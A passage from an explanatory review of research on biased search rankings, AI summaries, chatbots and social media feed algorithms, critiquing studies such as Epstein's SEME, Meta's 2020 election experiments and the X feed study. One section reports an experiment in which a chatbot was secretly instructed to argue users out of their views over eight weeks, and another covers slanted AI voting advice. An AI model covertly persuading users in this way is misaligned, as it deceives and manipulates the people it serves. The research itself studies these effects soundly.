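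Epstein and Robertson describe vote manipulation power as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that it adds the shifts from opposite rankings when it should average them. Her objection to that description is correct, since the net movement on Mechanical Turk was 19% of participants, not 37%. The number is still meaningful in a two-way race, where it equals the winning margin in a group that starts evenly split. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper on the order of YouTube videos, points this out. A final split of 65 to 35, for example, is a lead of 30 points. This interpretation fails with three candidates. In Zweig's example, there are three groups of 600, and each group's favoured candidate rises from 200 supporters to 420, which gives a vote manipulation power of 110%.

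The paper is best known for claiming that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more", and by up to 80% in some groups. Zweig traces the 20% to a second calculation for India, which left out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. This raised the result from 10.6% to 19.8%. The researchers argued that a search company could identify such people and avoid showing them the biased results. But some people change their answers at random, and if researchers discard only the changes away from the favoured candidate, the remaining changes will look like an effect of the rankings even if there is none.

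The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans on Mechanical Turk. The width of its confidence interval implies that only about 20 of them supported the favoured candidate at the start. The researchers looked at many subgroups, and the highest of many noisy results is likely to be an overestimate.

### Replications and tests of warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the Mechanical Turk experiment just before the 2015 British election, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. The 3,600 participants were mostly American. Vote manipulation power was 39.0%, or 19 percentage points. A banner warning that the page favoured one candidate cut this to 22.1% (11 points). Also labelling each result with the candidate it favoured cut it to 13.8% (6.5 points). Only alternating the results between the candidates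 eliminated the effect.

Among people who got no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the people who noticed it took it as a sign of the candidate's quality. The researchers did not randomly assign who noticed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Biased rankings can also shift opinions on issues, not only candidates. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. Support for the view the rankings favoured rose by 13, 15 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

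Epstein and Li attribute the effect to people learning, from thousands of simple factual searches, that the top result is usually right. An independent team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), tested whether order alone changes attitudes in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people with mild views on questions such as whether zoos should exist a single page of ten results, half for and half against, and varied only the order. Attitude change did not differ between the orders. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view most of the results they read supported.

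This is consistent with the election experiments, in which all or nearly all of the first-page results favoured one side and people spent most of their time on that page. It suggests that a biased ranking works mainly by determining which articles people read, and that a balanced first page might be enough to prevent the effect.

People with firm opinions may react differently from undecided voters. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) tested biased rankings on such people. In that study, 19% abandoned the search, and the researchers suspect a backlash.

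### Could participants have guessed the purpose?

Experimenter demand is participants' tendency to work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. The risk is obvious when people state a preference, read for a few minutes and then answer the same questions again. Random assignment does not remove it, because someone who has seen page after page praising Gillard can guess which answer the researchers expect.

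Epstein and Robertson can cite the masked experiments as evidence that biased rankings sway people who don't notice the bias. On Mechanical Turk, the 1,280 people in the biased groups who showed no awareness of the slant had a vote manipulation power of 36.3%, almost the same as the overall figure. But the researchers tested awareness by asking participants whether anything about the results had "bothered" them, then searching their comments for words such as "biased", so anyone who saw the slant and didn't mind it counted as unaware. They avoided a direct question because it would have prompted false reports, and they concede that they probably undercounted. When Epstein and Li left the bias unmasked, between 29% and 50% of participants noticed it.

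A second objection is that almost any information about two foreign politicians will sway people who have no opinion of them. The researchers ran the Indian experiment to address this, and they found the effect there too, but it was about a fifth as large as on Mechanical Turk. Participants' familiarity with the candidates is a likely reason, but it may not be the only one, since India had three candidates and well over half the participants already preferred Modi.

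All the experiments also measured stated preferences at the end of a single session, and none recorded how anyone voted. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be short-lived, but expect it would be stronger on a real search engine, which could repeat the exposure hundreds of times. Epstein and Li add that Kadoodle lacked the search suggestions and answer boxes that make Google more influential. These are reasonable conjectures, but repetition could equally give people more chances to notice the slant or hear the other side. The 2017 paper more cautiously calls its results an upper bound on the influence of ranking, because it used the most biased pages available and people unlikely to have strong views.

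### Slanted AI answers in place of a ranked list

Many search pages now open with a written answer, so a slant can influence people regardless of which links they click. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied an early form of this using biased answer boxes and a simulated voice assistant. Epstein and Li report that an answer box with the same bias as the search results shifted votes more than the results alone, and that people clicked on fewer links.

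Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none. Compared with the control pages, the two kinds of summary moved attitudes in opposite directions, by 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations (SD). Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 SD, but those that stressed benefits had no detectable effect on it (0.04 SD). Summaries affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though when the two kinds were tested separately, the difference was significant only for harm summaries. The study has the same limits as Kadoodle, since participants saw one page in one sitting and answered questions straight afterwards.

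Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) later ran a longer field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had people use it for a month before the test began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to eight weeks with either the ordinary version or one with hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

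Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The difference is partly because many users in the hidden-persuasion group never discussed basic income with the chatbot. After five weeks, the topic had come up with only a third of them, and with only 60% even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But if the instructions had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those who did encounter the topic was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.06 SD, which is still far below 0.36. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than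 a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it was probably largest. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.17 SD at first to 0.10 three weeks later.

This result weakens the argument that repeated exposure must add up to a large effect, but it does not settle the question for search engines. Someone who searches for a candidate's name is already looking for information about that candidate, so a biased results page would reach them immediately.

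Warnings may also reduce the influence of slanted chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some Americans before a conversation that the model favoured the party they opposed. The paper reports that perceived bias made the model less persuasive.

### From one search to an electorate

An effect per exposure measures how far people's preferences shift, on average, if they see the biased page. Estimating the effect on an election result also requires knowing how many voters are open to persuasion, how many of them see the page, and how much of the shift lasts until they vote.

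Take an invented electorate of one million, all of whom vote. If 10% are undecided, that is 100,000 people. If 20% of those see a biased ranking, it reaches 20,000. A shift of 15 percentage points moves 3,000 of them, and if half the shift lasts until election day, 1,500 votes change:

0.15 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points

So a 15-point effect in the laboratory becomes 0.15 points in the electorate. A 4-point shift, roughly what the Indian experiment found, would become 0.04 points. Small effects can still matter, because each vote that changes sides alters the lead by two votes. A 0.15-point shift would change the lead by 0.3 points, which is more than the 0.24% winning margin that Epstein and Robertson give for Australia in 2010.

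Their formula multiplies the share of voters with internet access by the share who are undecided and by vote manipulation power. With values of 80%, 10% and 25%, a search engine could overturn a lead of 2%. The formula has no term for how many undecided voters see the biased results or how long the effect lasts, so using it means assuming that they all see the results and that the effect doesn't fade.

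In a chapter published by ProMarket, Epstein went much further, writing that Google has probably been deciding upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper has a similar figure, nearly 25%, but it is the share of national elections won by less than 3% and doesn't show whether anyone influenced them. Overturning a 3% lead under the same assumptions about access and indecision would require a vote manipulation power of 37.5%. The measured power reached that level among Americans choosing between two unfamiliar Australians, but was far below it among Indian voters in a real campaign.

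### Evidence that a company has done it

The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased the search rankings and hid the bias, which showed that covert influence through search results is possible. The experiments provide no data on whether any company has done this.

In *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) said that Google shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Epstein's team collects search results and other content from the computers of more than 13,000 voters. This method is suitable for detecting whether results favour one side, even if everyone sees the same bias, which a comparison between Democrats and Republicans would miss. But to calculate how many votes that bias shifted, Epstein also needs an estimate of how much such results influence real voters, and the effects measured in laboratory experiments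 are a poor substitute.

A consistent lean in search results also doesn't establish intent. According to the 2015 paper, a company could attribute such a bias to the ordinary working of its algorithm, which partly reflects how popular websites are. In the testimony, Epstein said that political bias in Google's results stopped on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive. A sudden change on a known date is closer to evidence of intent than an average lean is, but it would still need checking against other changes to the software or the news at that time.

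The same problem arises with AI. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's voting advice for respondents to a German election survey with that of a model based on expert judgements. The language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents and the expert-based model recommended it to 20%, while 15% said they had voted for it. The language model hardly ever recommended the parties Die Linke and BSW. The paper mentions skewed training data and values imposed by the designers as possible causes. The recommendations would look the same in either case, so only evidence from inside the company, such as instructions to staff or a record of why engineers changed the model, could show which it was.

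## Facebook's chronological feed experiment in the 2020 US election

In September 2020, Facebook and Instagram switched a random group of consenting American users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. The experiment was part of the same collaboration between 17 academics and Meta (then called Facebook) as the study of audience segregation. It changed what people saw during a real election on the platforms they normally used, unlike the experiments with the mock search engine and the imitation of YouTube.

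### Recruitment and the switch

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. The researchers recruited volunteers through a survey invitation at the top of the feed. According to Iyer, 14.6 million people saw the invitation on Facebook and 193,880 (1.3%) consented. A supplement to a later paper from the project, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), reports that 75,189 Facebook users agreed to take part and completed both opening surveys. The project divided them at random among several experiments and a control group of 20,087, whose feeds the researchers did not change.

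People who accept such an invitation are unusual. The project also recruited heavy users, aiming for 72% of participants to have logged in on each of the previous 30 days. The researchers weighted the survey answers to resemble those of all Facebook users, but this corrects only for differences they had measured, such as how often people logged in.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, political knowledge and political participation.

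### What changed on the screen

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the algorithmic feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own press release, reports that the algorithmic group spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). Iyer reports that people in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them moved to other algorithmic feeds.

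The content changed too:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

These are relative changes. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%. If people also saw a fifth fewer posts, the number of posts they saw from such sources rose by only about a third.

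One likely reason for the rise is that Facebook's ranking normally demotes Pages and Groups that repeatedly share false stories, and a chronological feed does not. The fall in uncivil posts fits the idea that ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that provoke people. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The experiment also comes close to the test for a filter bubble described in the first section. According to Iyer, sources that shared the user's politics supplied 53.7% of the algorithmic feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, while sources from the other side supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. The algorithm therefore favoured sources with a clear political leaning over mixed ones. It did not change the balance between the two sides, since like-minded sources made up 72% of those with a clear leaning in both feeds.

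Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on issue polarization (division over policy), affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one), political knowledge or other key attitudes.

### Removing reshares and demoting like-minded sources

Two companion experiments kept the algorithm but changed part of what it showed. In the first, about 23,000 Facebook users got feeds without reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Removing reshares cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It had no significant effect on polarization, but users knew less about the news, because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting.

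In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring the feeds of all adult US users. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, Pages and Groups, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. The project's study of audience segregation did not include such figures for individual feeds.

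In an experiment with 23,377 users, Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, in the treatment group's feeds. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the posts that filled the gap came from sources with no clear leaning. People in the treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no significant effects on eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

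### What a precise null result excludes

A study can fail to find an effect because the effect is tiny or because the study is too small. The invented maternity ward experiment had only 400 people, and its interval of about −0.05 to 0.35 SD was too wide to show which was the case. If the Facebook experiment's 23,377 people were split into two equal groups, the interval would extend only about 0.026 SD either side of the estimate. Weighting the answers widens the interval, but it still limits the possible size of the effect much more tightly than the maternity ward experiment did.

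Nyhan and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are incompatible with any effect beyond a chosen limit in either direction. An ordinary significance test checks only whether they are incompatible with an effect of zero. For example, if the estimate is 0.03 SD, the standard error is 0.03 and the limit is 0.10, the estimate lies 2.3 standard errors below +0.10 and 4.3 above −0.10. Both distances exceed the 1.64 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the researchers can conclude that the effect is smaller than 0.10 SD in either direction.

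Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the tests indicated that the true effects were within about 0.10 SD of zero. The eighth estimate, which measured whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. The range just excludes zero, but the result was not significant after the researchers adjusted for running several tests. If anything, seeing fewer like-minded posts made people's votes and views slightly more consistent with their ideology, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

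Overall, the researchers ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is 2.4 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 20. This excludes an effect as large as that of AI summaries on health attitudes (about 0.25 SD), but not one as small as the 0.034 SD from eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion. For vote choice, the researchers designed the study to reliably detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points, so they could have missed a 1-point shift, which would be enough to decide a close state.

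These limits apply to demoting like-minded sources. They cannot simply be carried over to the chronological feed, which changed many other things.

An average could also hide effects on particular groups, including effects that cancel each other out. Nyhan and colleagues checked 272 subgroup estimates for their main outcomes, and none was significant after adjustment. Large effects on these groups are therefore unlikely, though subgroup estimates are less precise.

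There are good reasons to expect a small effect. News made up 6.7% of what the median user saw, so someone who scrolled past 250 posts a day would see about 17 news posts. Participants had already used Facebook, often for years, and three months of a different feed might not reverse the old feed's effects. Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and accept that increasing it might have had a larger effect. A later experiment on X found that switching a feed algorithm on and switching it off did not have equal and opposite effects.

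Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, argued in an interview that researchers are probably least likely to find a fall in polarization during an election (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone's feed became chronological. Facebook (2020) estimated that participants made up about 0.1% of eligible voters. Their friends kept algorithmic feeds, which still influenced what those friends read and shared, and politicians and newspapers had no reason to write differently. All that could change if everyone's feed did. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for this reason that randomised experiments rely on assumptions that can fail when researchers ask about effects on whole societies, and it recommends combining experiments with observational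 evidence. The objection is sound, but it leaves the large-scale effect unknown and is not evidence that the effect would be large.

### Independence by permission

Outside researchers could not have run these experiments without Meta. Meta paid for recruitment, surveys and data collection. The academics took no money for the project, and two of them, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the rest of the team. Academic lead authors had the final say over each analysis plan and paper, and everyone agreed to pre-register the studies. Meta could reject a proposed design on legal, privacy or practical grounds. It could also ask for changes to a draft to protect confidential information or meet legal obligations, but it could not block a paper because of its findings.

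These rules dealt with the most obvious danger, that a company would suppress unfavorable results. Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed more than 500 hours of meetings and judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

The academics could not work directly with users' raw data because they had turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay independent. Meta's researchers wrote the code that extracted the data, and the academics checked that code. However, the academics could not inspect existing Meta software, including the classifiers that estimated users' ideology and identified political posts. A classifier whose error rate varied between kinds of feed could distort a comparison, as the section on coding news text showed.

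The academics also had to know what data to ask for. Wagner recalled that one team wanted data on who was connected to whom and understood that Meta had refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced the order of the research. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments before other papers, and had told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent. The company didn't let the academics design new kinds of feed to test, so they couldn't look for anything better than the existing options.

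The academics' personal ties to Meta are harder to assess. Nine of the 17 declared that they had received Meta funding for other research. That doesn't show that their judgement was biased, and several members of the team were longstanding critics of the company.

When the papers came out, Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the changes had no detectable impact on polarization. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they were the only cause. Stroud and Tucker said, more cautiously, that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, and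 that they did not know why.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) to *Science*, which had published the experiment, raised a problem with the comparison group. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed to limit false stories about voter fraud. People at the company called such emergency measures "break-glass" changes. Guess and colleagues had not reported the 63 changes.

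Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. The fraction of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the months around that period. They compared this drop with the experiment, in which the fraction of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase, because 100 is about 41% less than 169.) They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

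The 24% and 40.9% figures have different bases, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Untrustworthy content made up about 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and 4.4% of the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 2.6/0.76 = 3.4% without them, which is 22% less than the chronological share instead of 41% less. If the changes had this effect only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the algorithmic share would have been 3.0% without them, which is 32% less than the chronological share.

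On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. The assumptions are open to doubt because one emergency measure, a "circuit breaker" meant to slow the viral spread of misinformation, could have affected both feeds. If it worked, people shared fewer false stories, so users with chronological feeds also saw fewer of them than they would have without it.

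The 24% drop also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. People may have turned to mainstream outlets to follow the vote count, which would lower the untrustworthy fraction without any change to the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues note that if the election brought a surge of misinformation, the algorithm changes may have reduced the fraction by more than 24%. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them.

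The dates are also uncertain. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists changes to the feed on 9, 12, 20 and 21 October, before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. The 2024 paper by González-Bailón and colleagues treats 9 October to 10 December as a period of intense moderation. It found that daily views of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election, then jumped the day after it. The academics asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures but did not get them. As one of them, David Lazer, told Northeastern University, Facebook "pressed many buttons", and nobody can say which ones had an effect.

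### A valid contrast with a changing comparison group

The random assignment still holds, because both groups lived through the same election and the same emergency and differed systematically only in their feeds. The experiment therefore validly estimates the effect of replacing Facebook's algorithm, as it ran between 24 September and 23 December 2020, with a chronological feed.

That estimate is difficult to apply to other times. If a hospital improves its standard treatment halfway through a trial comparing it with a new drug, the drug's advantage shrinks. The average difference over the trial would be correct for those months, but it would understate the drug's advantage for a hospital that still uses the old treatment. Whether a finding holds at another time is called temporal validity. It is a particular problem for research on platforms because companies can change an algorithm overnight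 without telling anyone.

Pre-registration did not protect the experiment from changes to Facebook's algorithm, because it bound the researchers and not Facebook's engineers. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better when it knows researchers are studying it. They present no evidence that Meta did this, and fear of unrest after the election is enough to explain the changes.

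The experiment's data could reduce the uncertainty. Because users were assigned at random, the groups can be validly compared for each week as well as for the whole period. If the gap in untrustworthy content widened when Meta introduced the emergency measures and narrowed when it withdrew them, that would be better evidence than a before-and-after comparison across all users.

### The reply, and which findings are affected

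Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the reply from Guess and colleagues, which *Science* published alongside the letter. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used outside the study period, and stressed that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook was running during the experiment. They maintained that the study's overall conclusions stood, and noted that the original paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm might affect how to interpret its findings.

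The reply is right about what the experiment estimated. But the earlier caveat, as Bagchi and colleagues quote it, was only that results might have differed with another ranking system as the alternative to Facebook's usual one. Readers could not tell from this that the usual system had itself changed during the experiment.

There is disagreement over who should have mentioned the changes. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, criticizes all of the original papers for not explicitly mentioning the emergency measures. *Science* also published an editorial. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*,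 describes the editorial as a way to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions.

The criticism applies most directly to the finding that Facebook's algorithm shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does. The algorithm may still do so in ordinary times, but the difference is probably not the same size. Findings about other content that tends to come from the same sources, such as partisan news, could also change.

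The finding that attitudes did not detectably change is less directly affected. If the ordinary algorithm shows more untrustworthy content, it is more like a chronological feed in that respect, and switching should matter less. But if it also shows more uncivil content, it is less like a chronological feed in that respect, and switching might matter more. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. During those three months, a chronological feed did not detectably reduce polarization.

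The emergency changes are unlikely to explain most of the drop in time spent, because untrustworthy sources supplied so little of the feed. This criticism also applies less to the two companion experiments, where the treatment and control groups both had algorithmic feeds, so ranking changes would have reached everyone. Their results still come from an unusual period, and removing reshares might cut more untrustworthy content when Facebook is doing less to suppress it.

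## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off in 2023

The Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it would have missed any effect of earlier exposure that persists after the switch. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. They didn't need the company's help, because X lets every user choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

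### Two experiments in one

The polling company YouGov invited 13,265 members of its American panel in July 2023 and screened out 3,434 who did not use X at least several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 completed the first survey, and 4,965 also completed the second about seven weeks later. Of those who completed both, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans, and two-thirds used X every day. YouGov paid them $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for the second survey, and sent two reminders.

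Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. YouGov's software then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. Among people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to stay with those assigned to switch gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

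| | Stayed on chronological (626 people) | Switched to algorithmic (580) | Stayed on algorithmic (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

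On the three political questions, the people who stayed on the chronological feed differed from the other three groups, which had similar results. One would expect this if using the algorithm moved people to the right and leaving it did not move them back. But it also makes the political findings depend heavily on one group of 626 people. If that group happened to be unusually liberal on these questions, all three results would be too large, so they are not independent confirmations.

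The researchers could not check this directly, because they asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey. They asked about party and feelings towards the parties in the first survey, and the randomly assigned groups were well balanced on those. Without a baseline for the other questions, "shifted" can only mean that the people who switched ended up more conservative than those who stayed, because the experiment does not show which group moved.

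### The combined index

Gauthier and colleagues combined related questions into indices to avoid picking out the most striking of many answers. Most of the indices are first principal components, which are sums of the answers weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. Questions whose answers tend to go together therefore count for more. One index covers all the questions on policy and current political news, and higher scores are more conservative.

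Switching the algorithm on raised this index by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 SD, if anything in the conservative direction (interval about −0.03 to 0.06), so the data rule out all but a very small move to the left.

The combined index of partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either experiment, with estimates of −0.004 SD for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 SD for switching it off. The interval for the first estimate extends only about 0.035 SD either side. This is much narrower than for the political questions, mainly because the researchers could adjust for each person's answers in the first survey. In the University of St.Gallen's summary, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may change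 faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks. That is plausible, but seven weeks of data can't show whether party loyalties would eventually change too.

### From assigned feed to actual use

These are intention-to-treat effects, so they compare people by the feed they were supposed to use. In the second survey, 85.4% reported that they had kept to it always or most of the time. To estimate the effect on compliers, the people whose feed depended on their assignment, the researchers divided by how much the assignment changed actual use:

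effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share using the algorithm if assigned to it − share using it if assigned to the chronological feed)

In the maternity ward example, only one group had people who ignored their assignment, so the divisor was simply the share who complied. On X, people in both groups could press the other tab. If compliance was the same in every group, 85.4% of those assigned to the algorithm used it, and so did 14.6% of those assigned to the chronological feed:

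0.124 / (0.854 − 0.146) = 0.124 / 0.708 = 0.175 SD

Dividing by 0.854 instead would give 0.145, which is too low if everyone who broke the rule used the wrong feed the whole time, as Gauthier and colleagues assumed in their main analysis. If these people spent half their time on the assigned feed, a divisor of about 0.85 would be correct. The correction widens the confidence interval in proportion to the estimate, so it makes the effect larger without strengthening the evidence for it.

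Participants may also misremember which feed they used, or overstate their compliance because YouGov was paying them for it. As a partial check, some participants installed a browser extension, which showed 89% of them on their assigned feed. But it recorded only the setting at the moment they ran it, and people willing to install research software probably comply more than most.

### People who dropped out

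Drop-out could bias the comparison if, for example, liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed abandoned the study. Gauthier and colleagues report that 21.9% of people assigned to the chronological feed dropped out, compared with 21.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic one. These figures may include people who received an assignment but never finished the first survey, since 6,043 people completed the first survey and 4,965 the second, a loss of only 17.8%. Drop-out was 22.7% among people who had to switch feeds and 20.9% among those who did not, which is the more relevant comparison.

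Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how far such a gap could distort the estimated effect. Of every 1,000 people who could stay on their usual feed, 791 finished, against 773 of those who had to switch. To make the shares equal, the method removes 18 finishers from the first group and recalculates the effect. It does this twice, once removing the 18 most conservative and once the 18 most liberal. If having to switch never made anyone more likely to finish, the true effect lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

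If the gap was the same among people who started on the chronological feed, and the index followed a bell curve, this trimming would move the estimate by about 0.06 SD either way, so the effect of 0.12 would become a range from about 0.07 to 0.18. Gauthier and colleagues did the full calculation for each outcome and concluded that drop-out did not drive their results.

### Is switching on really different from switching off?

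Showing that two results differ requires testing the difference between them, not just finding that one is significant and the other is not. For example, an estimate of 0.10 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19 is significant and an estimate of 0.08 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17 is not, yet the two are practically the same.

For this test, both estimates must measure the effect of having the algorithmic feed rather than the chronological one, so the switching-off estimate changes sign. The algorithm's effect on the combined index was 0.124 SD among people who started on the chronological feed and −0.017 SD among those who started on the algorithmic one, a difference of 0.141 SD. The published P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023. Because the two experiments involved different people, the standard error of the difference is √(0.043² + 0.023²) = 0.049. The difference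 is 2.9 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives less uniform results:

| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm's effect, chronological starters | Algorithm's effect, algorithmic starters | Difference, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined political index | 0.124 | −0.017 | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | −0.035 | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) |
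| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.123 | −0.007 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Follows of conservative activists | 0.185 | 0.010 | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.33) |
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.21) |

Switching the algorithm on significantly raised engagement and switching it off did not significantly lower it, but the two effects could easily be equal in size. The evidence for an asymmetry is borderline for views on the Trump investigations and much stronger for political opinions as a whole.

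Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, told PsyPost that they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in a single direction.

### What the algorithm promoted

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the feeds. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting, whichever one the person was using. Comparing the two feeds for the same user at the same moment is close to an ideal test of what the ranking does. In the first survey, 784 people ran the extension, and in the second, 599 did. It worked only in Chrome on desktop, so it recorded nothing from phones.

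The language model Llama 3 labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account. The researchers compared its labels with labels from human annotators and from simpler software based on word counts. Labelling errors that differ between the two feeds could still distort the measured differences between them, as with any automated labels.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
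|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

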